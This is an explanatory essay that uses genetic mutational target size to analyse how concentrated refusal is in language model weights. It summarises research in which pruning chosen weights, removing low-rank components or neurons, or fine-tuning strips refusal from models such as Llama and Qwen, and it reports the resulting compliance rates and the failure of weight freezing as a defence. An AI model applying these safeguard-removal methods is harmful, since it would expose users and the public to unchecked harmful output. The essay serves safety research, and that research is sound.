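# How large a target safety behavior presents to changes in a neural network's weights

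## Mutational targets in genetics and in neural networks

In genetics, the mutational target size of a trait is the number of places in the genome where a mutation would alter that trait. The larger the target, the more often random mutation changes the trait. With some adjustment, the idea also applies to trained neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, that engineers, hardware faults or further training can alter. In language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have studied the refusal of harmful requests most closely in this way. They have found that removing about 3% of a model's weights, or suppressing one internal direction, can strip out refusal. These findings suggest that refusal is a small target, which random changes should seldom affect even though deliberate ones can easily remove it. Whether the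 target is in fact small depends largely on which changes count as altering refusal, and geneticists have had to settle the same question for genes.

### The arithmetic of a target

*A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues, 2017) models the average number of new mutations affecting a trait as the mutation rate per site times the number of sites in the target. If every site mutates at the same rate, a trait with 1,000 sites gets ten times as many new mutations on average as a trait with 100.

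The sites are hard to count because many mutations in a relevant gene have no effect. Geneticists get around this in yeast, for example, by using the gene CAN1, which encodes a protein that carries the amino acid arginine into the cell. The protein also lets in canavanine, a poison that resembles arginine, so canavanine kills yeast with a working CAN1 gene, while yeast with a broken copy grow into colonies. Geneticists count these colonies to find the rate at which mutations break the gene.

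CAN1 is 1,773 base pairs long (a base pair is one letter of DNA). To find out how many of those letters matter, Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011), in *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*, sequenced the gene in 484 resistant mutants. They found 442 single-letter substitutions and 42 insertions or deletions. Of the substitutions, 101 had created a premature stop signal, which cuts the protein short and almost always ruins it, so the canavanine test should catch nearly all of them. Three of the 64 three-letter sequences in the genetic code are stop signals. If stops make up 3/64 of all substitutions, the total number of substitutions, including those that did not cause resistance, was 101 × 64/3, or about 2,155. Adding the 42 insertions and deletions gives roughly 2,197 mutations, of which 484, or 22%, produced resistance. Applied to the gene's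 1,773 base pairs, that percentage gives an effective target of about 391 base pairs.

Normal yeast in the same study became resistant at a rate of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ per cell division. Dividing by 391 gives about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per base pair per division. Dividing by the gene's full length instead would give a mutation rate too low by a factor of four and a half.

Earlier work implied a smaller target. Lang and Murray (2008), in *Estimating the per-base-pair mutation rate in the yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, put the mutation rate at CAN1 at 6.44 × 10⁻¹⁰ per base pair. Their rate of canavanine resistance, which *The distribution of beneficial mutational effects between two sister yeast species* gives as 1.52 × 10⁻⁷, is 236 times as large, so the effective target was 236 base pairs. Differences between the yeast strains may explain part of the gap. Herr and colleagues sequenced mutants from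 strains with defective DNA proofreading and repair, whose errors were almost all substitutions, while the figure of 236 came from normal cells with a different mix of errors. The two careful estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, even though CAN1 is one of the most thoroughly studied genes in biology, with a known sequence and a yes-or-no test. Estimates for neural networks should be treated as at least that uncertain.

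The target's size also depends on how strong an effect the experimenter requires. For mouse cells, Herr and colleagues estimated the target for resistance to ouabain, a poison that blocks the pump cells use to move sodium and potassium. Substitutions in any of sixteen codons (the three-letter words) of the pump's gene can protect human cells against low doses. At the much higher dose used in the mouse experiments, they judged that substitutions in only two codons would protect the cells, for a target of about 5 base pairs per gene copy. This target is smaller than CAN1's partly because the dose is high and partly because resistance requires a different kind of mutation. Yeast become resistant to canavanine when any of hundreds of mutations breaks a protein, whereas a mouse cell becomes resistant to ouabain only if its pump stops binding the poison but still works.

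Definitions in human genetics build the threshold in. Simons, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits*, count only sites where a mutation's effect exceeds some small value fixed in advance, and they find that target sizes vary by orders of magnitude among 95 human traits. Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, put the median target at about 1.32% of the genome for brain-related traits, against 0.27% for others. In a genome of three billion base pairs, 1.32% is about 40 million sites. How much the cutoff matters is plainest in yeast growth. By the best-fitting model of Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*,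 7.5% of mutations slow growth by more than 1%, and another 88% slow it by less. Depending on the cutoff, then, growth is either a modest target or nearly the whole genome. (The data cannot say which of the tiny effects are real: the 95% confidence interval for the share of substitutions with no effect at all runs from 0% to 94%.)

### A trait with scattered causes

A trait can have a large mutational target without having a large set of genes devoted to it. In *A broad mutational target explains a fast rate of phenotypic evolution*, Besnard, Picao-Osorio and colleagues (2020) studied two species of nematode worm, focusing on P3.p, one of six cells that can contribute to the worm's vulva. The cell divides in some worms but not in others, even when the worms are genetically identical, and the frequency of division evolves much faster than the behavior of the neighboring cells. This fast evolution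 could be because a few relevant stretches of DNA mutate unusually often (geneticists call these hotspots), or because mutations in many different places can alter the trait.

The team used lines of worms bred for 250 generations from a single parent per generation, which lets mutations accumulate with very little natural selection. They chose lines in which the frequency of P3.p division had shifted from the ancestor's by 19% to 53%, sequenced six of them, and found 595 new mutations. In five lines, they crossed the worms back to the ancestor to locate the responsible mutation, then edited the suspected gene in the ancestor's genome. The edit reproduced the change in all five cases.

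The five mutations were in five different regions of the genome. Only one was in a gene of the Wnt pathway, the signaling system that biologists already knew controlled this cell. Another was in a general regulator of gene transcription, a third in a regulator of protein production, and the other two in genes with no known function. None was in a mutation hotspot, since 75 other lines, with 3,469 mutations among them, had no mutation at any of the five positions. Yang and Rifkin (2020), in *A larger target leads to faster evolution*, interpret this as evidence that the target is much broader than anyone had thought.

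Five hits are a small sample, though. If only five genes could alter the trait, all equally likely to mutate, five independent hits would all land in different genes about 4% of the time. With ten such genes, the figure would be 30%. So the fact that the five hits landed in different genes makes a tiny target unlikely, but it doesn't show that the target is huge. The stronger evidence is the variety of the genes and the team's finding that mutating three more genes from the same transcription complex also shifts P3.p.

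Besnard and colleagues attribute the breadth to the cell's position. P3.p is at the weak end of a Wnt signal gradient, where the dose is close to the level that triggers division. Even a slight change to the signal, the cell's place in the gradient or its response can therefore almost always affect whether it divides. The next cell along, P4.p, gets a more reliable dose, and its fate varied about a tenth as much under mutation. Target size thus depends partly on how close a trait is to a threshold, so the same machinery can present a large target in one cell and a small one in its neighbor.

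At least three of the five mutations also altered body shape, fertility or some other trait that matters for survival. Geneticists use the term pleiotropy when one site affects several traits. The phrase "the genes for P3.p" is therefore misleading, since most of these genes have other functions and affect P3.p as a side effect. Besnard and colleagues had picked lines with large changes, and they note that mutations with small effects might be less pleiotropic.

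### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. When the model processes a text, each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes a new list of numbers, called its activation, to the next layer. Activations change with the text, while the weights stay the same across conversations. Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023 and that safety researchers have used heavily, has about 7 billion weights, and the activation at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers per token.

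A model trained only on internet text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it further to decline such requests, a behavior called refusal. Researchers measure refusal by giving the model a set of harmful requests and calculating the share it carries out, called the harmful compliance rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) proposes a repair for specialized models that have lost their safety training. As is typical, it reports two numbers together: the average harmful compliance rate fell from about 70% to about 13%, and the models kept about 88% of their specialist knowledge.

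The second number is needed because a model that produces gibberish or refuses every request also carries out no harmful ones. A low compliance rate is good news only if the model still works. Harmful compliance therefore looks more like ouabain resistance than canavanine resistance, because the change has to knock out one function and spare the rest. That should make the target smaller than a count of everything refusal depends on would suggest.

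Refusal is also only one part of alignment, which is whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or hide its own mistakes. Most of the experiments measure refusal because it is easy to test and nearly binary. The target size for honesty cannot be inferred from the target size for refusal, just as the target size for P4.p cannot be inferred from that for P3.p.

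### One site or nearly all of them

A yeast cell usually copies its 12 million base pairs without error, and when an error occurs, it typically alters one site. Most changes to a neural network, such as further training or random noise, instead move nearly every weight by a small amount. Faults in computer memory are an exception and more closely resemble mutation. A base pair can change into only three alternatives, but a weight can move by any amount, so "a random change to a weight" means little without a stated size.

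Researchers who evolve neural networks instead of training them have long used "mutation" to mean a change spread across many weights. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) starts with Gaussian noise that has the same spread on every weight, then describes ways to shape the noise so that the network's responses to a stored set of inputs change only a little. "Safe" here means that a mutation preserves what the network can already do; it does not refer to harmful requests. The method relies on the fact that two changes of equal size can have very different effects on behavior, which also matters for refusal.

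The closest biological analogue to adding noise to every weight is a cell with a very high mutation rate. Herr and colleagues raised the mutation rate in yeast and found that the cells tolerated an increase of more than a thousandfold, then stopped forming colonies over a narrow range. At that threshold, each gene had about a one in a thousand chance of breaking per division. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so each division broke about six genes, on average one of them essential for life. A single random mutation rarely kills a yeast cell, but enough of them at once nearly always will. For the same reason, a neural network that tolerates small noise may not tolerate larger noise.

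Language model researchers call a behavior sparse when it depends on few weights or units, and brittle when small chosen changes destroy it. They use the term "safety basin" when random changes leave refusal almost unaffected within some distance of the original weights, but not beyond it. The genetic reading is an interpretation of these results. Its advantage is that one has to ask how likely a given kind of change is to do harm, which the terms "sparse" and "brittle" leave open.

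### Three measures of a target

One way to measure the target is to count weights, as geneticists count sites. The 3% figure for refusal is such a count. Another way is to count neurons, the units in a layer that each produce one number. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) copied the activity of selected neurons from safety-trained models into earlier versions of the same models. Copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in three models, was enough to recover over 90% of the safety performance, while copying random sets of the same size was not. Damage to other neurons could still impair safety, because the copied activity has an effect only when the rest of the network responds to it.

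Another way is to count directions. A direction is a way of changing many numbers at once in fixed proportions, such as raising the first by two units for each unit the second falls. Suppressing a single direction in the activations can remove refusal. The count is then one, even though that direction may involve all 4,096 numbers and no individual number is special.

The remaining measure is the probability that a change of a stated kind and size does a stated amount of harm. Geneticists use this measure too. *Contrasting Properties of Gene-Specific Regulatory, Coding, and Copy Number Mutations* reports that 2.98% of yeast cells treated with a mutation-causing chemical had altered activity in one marker gene. This gave a usable estimate of the target without locating any sites, but the figure applies only to that chemical at that dose.

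Measures of target size can differ widely, as a toy example shows. Two networks, A and B, each have a million weights and refuse harmful requests as long as a score, which starts at 1, stays above zero. The score in A is one of the weights, and the score in B is the sum of all the weights divided by 1,000. Refusal is therefore a target of one weight in A and a million weights in B, but a target of one direction in both. Adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every weight shifts the score in both networks by a random amount with the same standard deviation, so refusal fails about 2.3% of the time. Lowering one randomly chosen weight by 2 instead makes refusal fail one time in a million in A and never in B, where the score drops by only 0.002.

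An aimed change can succeed at a much smaller size. In A it lowers the one weight that matters by slightly more than 1, and in B it lowers every weight by slightly more than 0.001. In both cases the total length of the change (the square root of the summed squares) is about 1, compared with about 500 for the noise that failed 98% of the time.

The gap arises because a random direction in a space with many dimensions usually overlaps very little with any one fixed direction. If a change of length 1 points in a random direction among *n* dimensions, its squared components add up to 1. No dimension is favored, so each squared component averages 1/*n*, and the change's overlap with a fixed direction (its component along that direction) is typically about 1/√*n*. Simons and colleagues used the same step in 2017 for mutations that affect many human traits at once, where the average squared effect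 on one trait is the total squared effect divided by the number of traits. For the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 2 activation, the typical overlap is 1/64, or 1.6%. For 7 billion weights, it is about 0.001%. Fewer than one random direction in a million overlaps a fixed direction by more than five times 1/√*n*.

This is less reassuring if refusal depends on *k* independent directions instead of one, because the typical overlap then rises to √(*k*/*n*). With a hundred directions among 4,096, the overlap would be about 16%. The 1/√*n* overlap also implies a small effect only when the total length of the change is fixed. If noise of fixed size is added to each weight, the total length of the change grows in proportion to √*n*, which cancels the 1/√*n*. This is why the noise in the toy case moved the score by 0.5 and would have done so with a billion weights.

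The calculation also assumes that refusal responds only to movement along its own direction, and in proportion to that movement. Pleiotropy makes this doubtful for real models. A model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful, so refusal also depends on the weights used for ordinary reading. A random change with no component along the refusal direction can therefore still alter refusal by damaging the model's comprehension. The harmful compliance rate could then rise if the model no longer recognizes the danger, or fall if it can no longer write a coherent answer.

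## Removing the weights that refusal depends on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), a group based at Princeton University, claim that refusal depends on about 3% of a model's weights. They wanted to explain why safety training is so easily undone, sometimes by further training on harmless data. They suspected that only a few weights are dedicated to refusal. To test this, they looked for the smallest set of weights that, when set to zero, would end refusal but leave the model otherwise working.

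They used the Llama 2 chat models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Their paper calls the removed items "neurons", a word that usually means a whole unit with thousands of weights attached. Theirs are single weights, as Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*

### Scoring each weight twice

Ideally one would zero each weight in turn and see how much worse the model became at refusing. With 7 billion weights that is impractical, so Wei and colleagues estimated the answer. They took 128 harmful requests, each paired with the model's own refusal, and computed the loss, a number that rises as the model finds the recorded reply less probable. A standard calculation gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once. Since zeroing a weight moves it by its own value, the weight times its slope approximates the resulting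 change in loss:

score of *w* = average over the examples of |*w* × slope of the loss at *w*|

Multiplying a weight of 0.02 by its slope of 5, for example, gives a score of 0.1. Engineers had already used this score, called SNIP, to choose which weights to remove when compressing a network. Wei and colleagues used it to find the weights that refusal depends on.

Weights that handle reading and grammar also score highly, so a high score doesn't mean that a weight is specific to refusal. The team therefore scored every weight again on ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then dropped from the list of top refusal weights any that also ranked near the top for ordinary tasks.

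In one setting, this subtraction excluded about half of the top refusal weights, compared with the few percent expected by chance. Many of the weights that matter most to refusal therefore also affect other behaviors, much as a pleiotropic gene affects several traits.

The score assumes that each weight is the only one to change and that the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero. Neither assumption holds when 200 million weights are removed at once. The procedure can find a set whose removal disables refusal, but it can't guarantee that this is the smallest such set.

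### What the removal did to refusal and to ability

Wei and colleagues tested the altered models on 100 harmful requests that they had not used for scoring. They counted a reply as compliance if it contained no stock refusal phrases. They measured general ability as average accuracy on six tests of reading, science and common sense. The 7-billion-weight model originally complied with almost none of the harmful requests and had an accuracy of 0.58. Removing 2.41% of its weights raised compliance to 92% and lowered accuracy to 0.51. In the larger model, removing 2.15% of the weights produced 98% compliance and an accuracy of 0.53.

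Removing the top refusal weights without the subtraction also ended refusal in the smaller model, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four, so random guessing would average 0.375. A model at 0.35 has stopped working, and its lack of refusals is weak evidence of compliance, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases either. The subtraction is needed to separate the loss of refusal from general damage to the model.

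The drop from 0.58 to 0.51, though, removes about a third of the original model's margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues describe the effect on ability as mild, which seems to understate it for the 7-billion-weight model.

Removing fewer weights had less effect on refusal of plain requests. With 0.46% to 0.94% of its weights removed, the smaller model complied with 6% to 21% of them. The team also tried adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that attackers append to a request to provoke an answer. The unmodified 13-billion-weight model resisted every suffix. After the team removed less than 1% of its weights, it complied with at most 30% of plain requests, but the same suffixes worked on 82% to 92% of requests. The size of the target therefore depends on how demanding the test is, as it does for ouabain resistance in mouse cells.

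The team also removed directions instead of individual weights. A weight matrix in the smaller model can be broken into 4,096 of these components, each spread across the whole matrix. Removing at most six from each matrix, chosen because they mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks, raised compliance to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. Refusal in this model is therefore a target of about 3% when measured in individual weights and at most 0.15% when measured in components, though removing those components slightly changes nearly every weight in the matrices.

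Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another. For about half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers reduced refusal less, for the same loss of ability, than removing the weights found by subtraction. Information about harm seems to be available throughout the network, so the fragile part is probably how the model uses it.

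### Repeats on the same model and on newer ones

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model but scored each weight differently, multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives. Their result was close to the original. Removing 2.95% of the weights gave 91% compliance and lowered accuracy on their own set of tests from 52.2% to 47.1%.

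When they restricted the removal to one type of weight matrix, they reached 53% compliance, with accuracy at 51.6%, after removing 0.19% of the model, which is still about 13 million weights. This is hard to reconcile with the 6% to 21% compliance that Wei and colleagues found after larger removals. The difference may come from the scores used, or from the prompts, since Wei and colleagues put standing instructions before each plain request, which could have strengthened refusal.

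The best evidence from newer models comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Wei also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not a fully independent check. The researchers applied the 2024 method to Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. The refusal rate fell from 85% to 11% in Llama and from 100% to 19% in Qwen. Average accuracy on the same six tests fell by only 0.02 in each, and accuracy on trivia questions fell by 0.05.

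A stricter judge, a classifier that gives high scores only to replies with specific, usable harmful content, also scored the altered models at 0.78 and 0.64 out of 1. The models were therefore producing real answers, not just leaving out the apology. On this evidence, the original finding still holds, and the alteration reduces general ability less than it did in Llama 2.

Those tests of general ability missed some damage, however. Orgad and colleagues asked the models whether various requests were harmful. The Qwen model answered yes for 99% of harmful requests before the removal and 18% afterwards. The Llama model still classified harmful requests correctly but labeled 63% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. When they asked the altered Qwen model to explain why a request to pirate software was harmful, it answered that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

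The subtraction protects only the abilities that appear in the ordinary examples. The researchers had filtered anything about safety out of those examples, so the ability to judge harm was not protected. The weights that the method isolates are therefore specific to refusal only in the sense that removing them spares trivia and common sense. In the Qwen model, refusal may have failed partly because the model no longer recognized harmful requests.

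Other researchers report similar sparsity at the level of whole neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes attacks that switch off a few thousand neurons, and reproduces such attacks on models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Anyone can download the weights of all these models, and the largest that Orgad and colleagues tested has 32 billion weights. Researchers outside the leading companies can't run the experiment on those companies' strongest models.

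### Removing weights at random

The most relevant test for target size was a side experiment in which Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest refusal scores and compared the result with removing weights at random. They wanted to know whether the low-scoring weights might be bad for safety.

In the 7-billion-weight model, removing the lowest-scoring weights left accuracy largely stable and made the model slightly harder to attack. Compliance with plain requests stayed near zero even after more than half of the weights were gone. Random removal did far more harm. Removing 10% of the weights at random left accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably reduced the model's resistance to attack. The slight gain in resistance from removing low-scoring weights is fragile. In the 13-billion-weight model, the SNIP score again gave a slight gain, but an alternative score made the model easier to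 attack.

Chosen and random removals differ so much because a random removal misses most of the critical weights. The critical 3% of the model's 7 billion weights is 210 million weights. If someone deletes 210 million weights at random, each critical weight has a 3% chance of being among them. The deletion therefore removes about 6.3 million critical weights and leaves the other 97% in place, whereas a chosen deletion of the same size removes all 210 million. The number of critical weights removed at random varies little, with a standard deviation of only about 2,400. To remove half of the critical weights, a random deletion would have to remove about half of the model.

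A random 3% deletion removes 6.3 million critical weights, or 0.09% of the model. Wei and colleagues removed five times as many chosen weights, 0.46% of the model, and compliance with plain requests was still only 6%. This suggests that a random 3% deletion should barely affect refusal. Karamat and Chamon's result is less reassuring, because they got 20% compliance after removing just 0.04% of the weights. But they took all of those weights from one kind of matrix, while a random deletion removes the same small share of every part of the critical set.

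The random deletion also removes 3% of the weights that serve grammar, memory and everything else. Because it doesn't target refusal, refusal and general ability should decline together, as they did at 10%. Random deletion should almost never remove refusal while leaving the rest of the model working.

That conclusion rests more on arithmetic than on direct tests. Karamat and Chamon left random baselines to future work. Orgad and colleagues did run a random control, matched to the number, location and size of the weights they had removed, and it changed neither harmfulness nor ability. But they had identified those weights for a different behavior, writing harmful answers, and the set was at most about 0.001% of the model. Deleting so few weights at random would be expected to do nothing, whether or not refusal is a small target.

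### One sufficient set and the whole target

The 3% figure differs from a target size in genetics because the 210 million weights it counts are enough to break refusal only when removed together. When geneticists say that CAN1 has a target of 391 base pairs, they mean roughly that a mutation at any one of those sites is enough to break the gene. Deleting just one of the 210 million weights almost certainly does nothing, since most weights in models of this size are unimportant on their own. If a mutation means the loss of one weight, then refusal may have a target of nearly zero, and the experiment by Wei and colleagues corresponds to a cell with 210 million mutations, all in chosen places.

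Even if the smallest set of weights whose removal ends refusal were tiny, its size would not determine how likely refusal is to fail when a random weight is lost. Suppose two networks have 7 billion weights each. In the first, refusal fails only if one particular weight is lost. In the second, it fails if any one of 3.5 billion weights is lost. The smallest set contains one weight in both networks, but the chance that losing a random weight ends refusal is one in 7 billion in the first and one in two in the second.

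Finding a small set of weights whose removal disables refusal proves that a chosen change can be small. Target size is the number of all changes that would disable refusal, and finding one such set isn't enough to estimate it. Some of the other changes may be in places nobody has thought to look, as they were for the worm cell P3.p.

The 3% may also overestimate how many weights a chosen change needs to remove. Orgad and colleagues applied the 2024 method to three newer models and found that removing only the selected weights within five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model, reproduced the full effect. Most of the original set was therefore unnecessary. With a different scoring rule, they also found a second set, about 2,600 times smaller than the first and probably tens of thousands of weights, whose removal also eliminates refusal.

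If the small set and the large one share no weights, there are at least two separate ways to remove refusal by deletion, and perhaps many more. Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02% in the Llama model and call it near zero. Whether it is depends on what the percentage is a share of. Elsewhere in the paper they measure overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the number in the two sets combined. On that measure, if one set is 2,600 times smaller than the other, the overlap can't exceed about 0.04%, even if the large set contains the whole small set. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the small set belongs to the large one. If the percentage is instead a share of the small set, the two sets are almost disjoint.

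So this comparison can't settle how many separate sets there are, though Li and colleagues report that sets found from different example requests also overlap only partly. However many there are, the size of the set identified as safety-critical varies by a factor of thousands depending on the search method.

### Freezing the critical weights

If changes could damage refusal only through the critical weights, protecting those weights would protect refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (further training) the 7-billion-weight model on ordinary instructions and answers, which can erode refusal even when no one intends it. They froze the weights with the highest refusal scores, so that only the rest could change, and repeated the experiment with more and more of the model frozen. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model carried out afterwards.

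| Training examples | None frozen | 10% frozen | 19% frozen | 29% frozen | 48% frozen | 67% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 52% | 40% | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| 50 | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| 100 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against the lightest training, which used ten examples: compliance fell from 53% with nothing frozen to 23% with two-thirds of the model frozen. With 100 examples, freezing made almost no difference. Freezing nearly half of the weights, many times the 3% whose removal ends refusal, left compliance at 94%, and freezing 67% left it at 89%. The test had 100 requests, so this five-point difference could be due to chance.

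When 67% of the weights were frozen, the third left free to train had the lowest refusal scores. Using nearly the same ranking, Wei and colleagues could delete that many low-scoring weights and still see almost no compliance with plain harmful requests. Training can therefore destroy refusal by changing weights that could be deleted without harming it.

A low score means that the weight, at its present value, contributes little to refusal, so setting it to zero changes little. Training can still change the weight so that, for example, it pushes the model toward an answer strongly enough to outweigh an intact refusal mechanism. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original one. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which weights matter for changes other than removal.

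Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a harsher version of the test on six newer models from four families. They trained the models on examples of harmful requests being answered and froze whole layers instead of scattered weights. To choose the layers, they first let the training remove refusal. They then copied the original model's activations into the damaged model, one layer at a time, to find the earliest layer at which refusal came back. They froze all layers up to that depth and trained again from the start.

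In Llama 3.1 8B this meant freezing 18 of the 32 layers. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 1% of requests, down from at least 92%, and the other five models did no better. When the team repeated the copying in the Llama model, refusal came back only at layers 27 and 28, rather than at layer 15 as it had before the freeze, so the damage had moved to the layers that could still change.

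Freezing did preserve refusal in the Llama model against ten harmful examples, though not against 25. In all six models, a separate classifier for harmfulness also rated fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen. Lee and colleagues conclude that locating where a model computes a behavior doesn't show that anyone can defend it there.

Training can also change how concentrated refusal is. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko located the critical neurons in four models, then gradually switched them off while training the models to keep refusing. Once all of these neurons were off, any remaining refusal had to come from elsewhere in the network. They then searched the retrained models for critical neurons and removed three times as many as had been enough to disable refusal in the original models, but the retrained models complied with few harmful requests. They did not test the models against fine-tuning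 on harmful examples. The small set that Wei and colleagues found appears to reflect how developers had trained those models, and a different training method can produce a model in which removing a set of that size weakens refusal much less.

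## Whether different searches find the same safety weights

If refusal has weights of its own, searches that start from different harmful requests should find mostly the same ones. In February 2026, Li and colleagues tested this for four published methods of locating safety weights and concluded that current methods don't find a stable region. The overlap they measured is lower than one might hope, but it fits a region where some weights turn up in every search and others vary about as well as it fits no region at all.

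### Ten searches with each method

The four methods select different parts of a model. Wei and colleagues select single weights, using either the SNIP score or Wanda, a score based on the weight's size and incoming signal. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. NLSR selects entries in a small add-on that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers.

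For the first three methods, the team assembled ten sets of harmful requests: one from the method's original paper and nine from a large public collection. They ran each method on all ten and compared the results by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = number of weights in all ten results ÷ number of weights in at least one result

An IoU of 1 means that the ten results are identical, and 0 means that no weight appears in all ten. Two sets of 100 weights that have 50 in common score only 0.33, because the 50 shared weights are divided by the 150 distinct weights in the two sets combined.

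The team also ran each method on ordinary instructions, removed from all ten results the weights that ranked high on those instructions, and recalculated the overlap. The ranges below cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

| Method | Overlap of ten results | Overlap without general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
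| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

When Li and colleagues tested SafeLayer, only the first of its two steps proved reliable. That step looks for the depth at which a model's activations begin to differ between harmful and harmless requests, and it found nearly the same depth with all ten datasets. The second step is meant to find where the block of safety layers ends. It rescales the weights in a candidate block and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The original scoring code was not available, so the team used GPT-4 as the judge, and they could not reproduce the published results. With three sets of questions, Llama 2's refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, which is hard to reconcile with a single block of safety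 layers.

### How much agreement the scores imply

Chance can't explain these overlaps. If ten searches each picked 1% of the weights at random, the probability that all ten would pick a given weight would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. In a model with 7 billion weights, the expected number of shared weights would be essentially zero. SNIP with a 1% cutoff scored 0.29 on a Llama 2 model of that size. NLSR, which keeps the top 20% of entries, scored only 0.01, but even that is almost 100,000 times what chance would give.

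The ten results can have most of their weights in common even with an IoU of 0.29. Suppose 80% of each result is common to all ten and the other 20% appears in no other result. Counting each result as one unit, the union is 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the IoU is 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29. This 80% is the largest common share possible at that score. The smallest is about 31%, which occurs if each of the remaining weights is missing from just one result. Between about 20 million and 55 million weights therefore appeared in all ten results.

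However, some of that agreement has nothing to do with safety. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the requests used, so every search favors large weights. This may partly explain why Wanda's results overlap so much. The overlap between random sets is therefore too easy to beat, and the overlap between searches for some unrelated behavior would be a better comparison.

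A ten-way score also can't be higher than the overlap between the two results that agree least, so one unusual dataset can pull it down. This happened with SafeNeuron on Llama 3. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time, the last one reduced the overlap by only 3.3% if it came from the public collection, but by 23.7% if it was the dataset from the original paper.

If the region had no core and every neuron in it were equally likely to be picked each time, a final score of 0.19 would mean each new dataset cut the overlap by about 15%. A fall of 3.3% suggests that the shared set had almost stopped shrinking for requests from one collection. But adding the other collection removed nearly a quarter of the remaining overlap, and adding a third collection might do the same. The data support a core for similar requests better than a core for all harmful requests.

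The weights a search finds also depend on the topic of the requests. When each dataset covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda found more similar weights for topics that were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 across only ten pairs of topics. For SafeNeuron, the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.28.

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *NeST*. They trained a simple classifier on the activations in each layer to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then kept the neurons it relied on most. Across ten models, the neurons found with two different collections of harmful prompts had an average IoU of 0.90. Part of this agreement may come from using the same harmless prompts both times. The method also finds neurons that respond to harmful content, which may not be the ones that produce a refusal.

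In their other test, Behrouzi and colleagues kept the data the same and changed only the random seed used to train the classifier. The average IoU was 0.77, and they attribute most of the variation to neurons near the cutoff. Ten searches that agreed this well in pairs would have a ten-way IoU of about 0.25 if all the neurons were equally likely to drop out, or 0.40 if the searches shared a fixed core and no other neuron appeared in more than one of them. Noise in a search can therefore produce ten-way scores like those for SNIP even when the requests stay the same.

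Li and colleagues allow for this reading, suggesting that a safety region could be an area without a precise boundary. They describe their results as a test of consistency, not a refutation of the methods' demonstrated effects.

### Different weights with the same effect

A more direct test than counting shared weights is to change the weights found with one kind of request and see whether the model's answers to another kind change. Orgad and colleagues did this with the tiny set of weights that models need to write harmful answers. They removed the weights identified from one category of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, after excluding prompts that belonged to both. This greatly reduced harmful answers in almost every pairing of categories. The sets for malware and physical harm also had many weights in common, while the overlap between a harmful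 category and trivia questions was close to zero.

The researchers' controls make it less likely that the method would find a separate set of weights for anything it was applied to. Removing the weights that ranked just below the cutoff did not have the same effect. When the researchers tried to isolate factual knowledge in the same way, they could not remove it without damaging other abilities.

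The separation also seems to come from training. Across the published training stages of OLMo 3 7B, the separation grew gradually and became clearest after training on preferences between answers. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation once the team had disabled refusal. This is good evidence for localization, but it concerns how models write harmful answers, and refusal may be organized differently.

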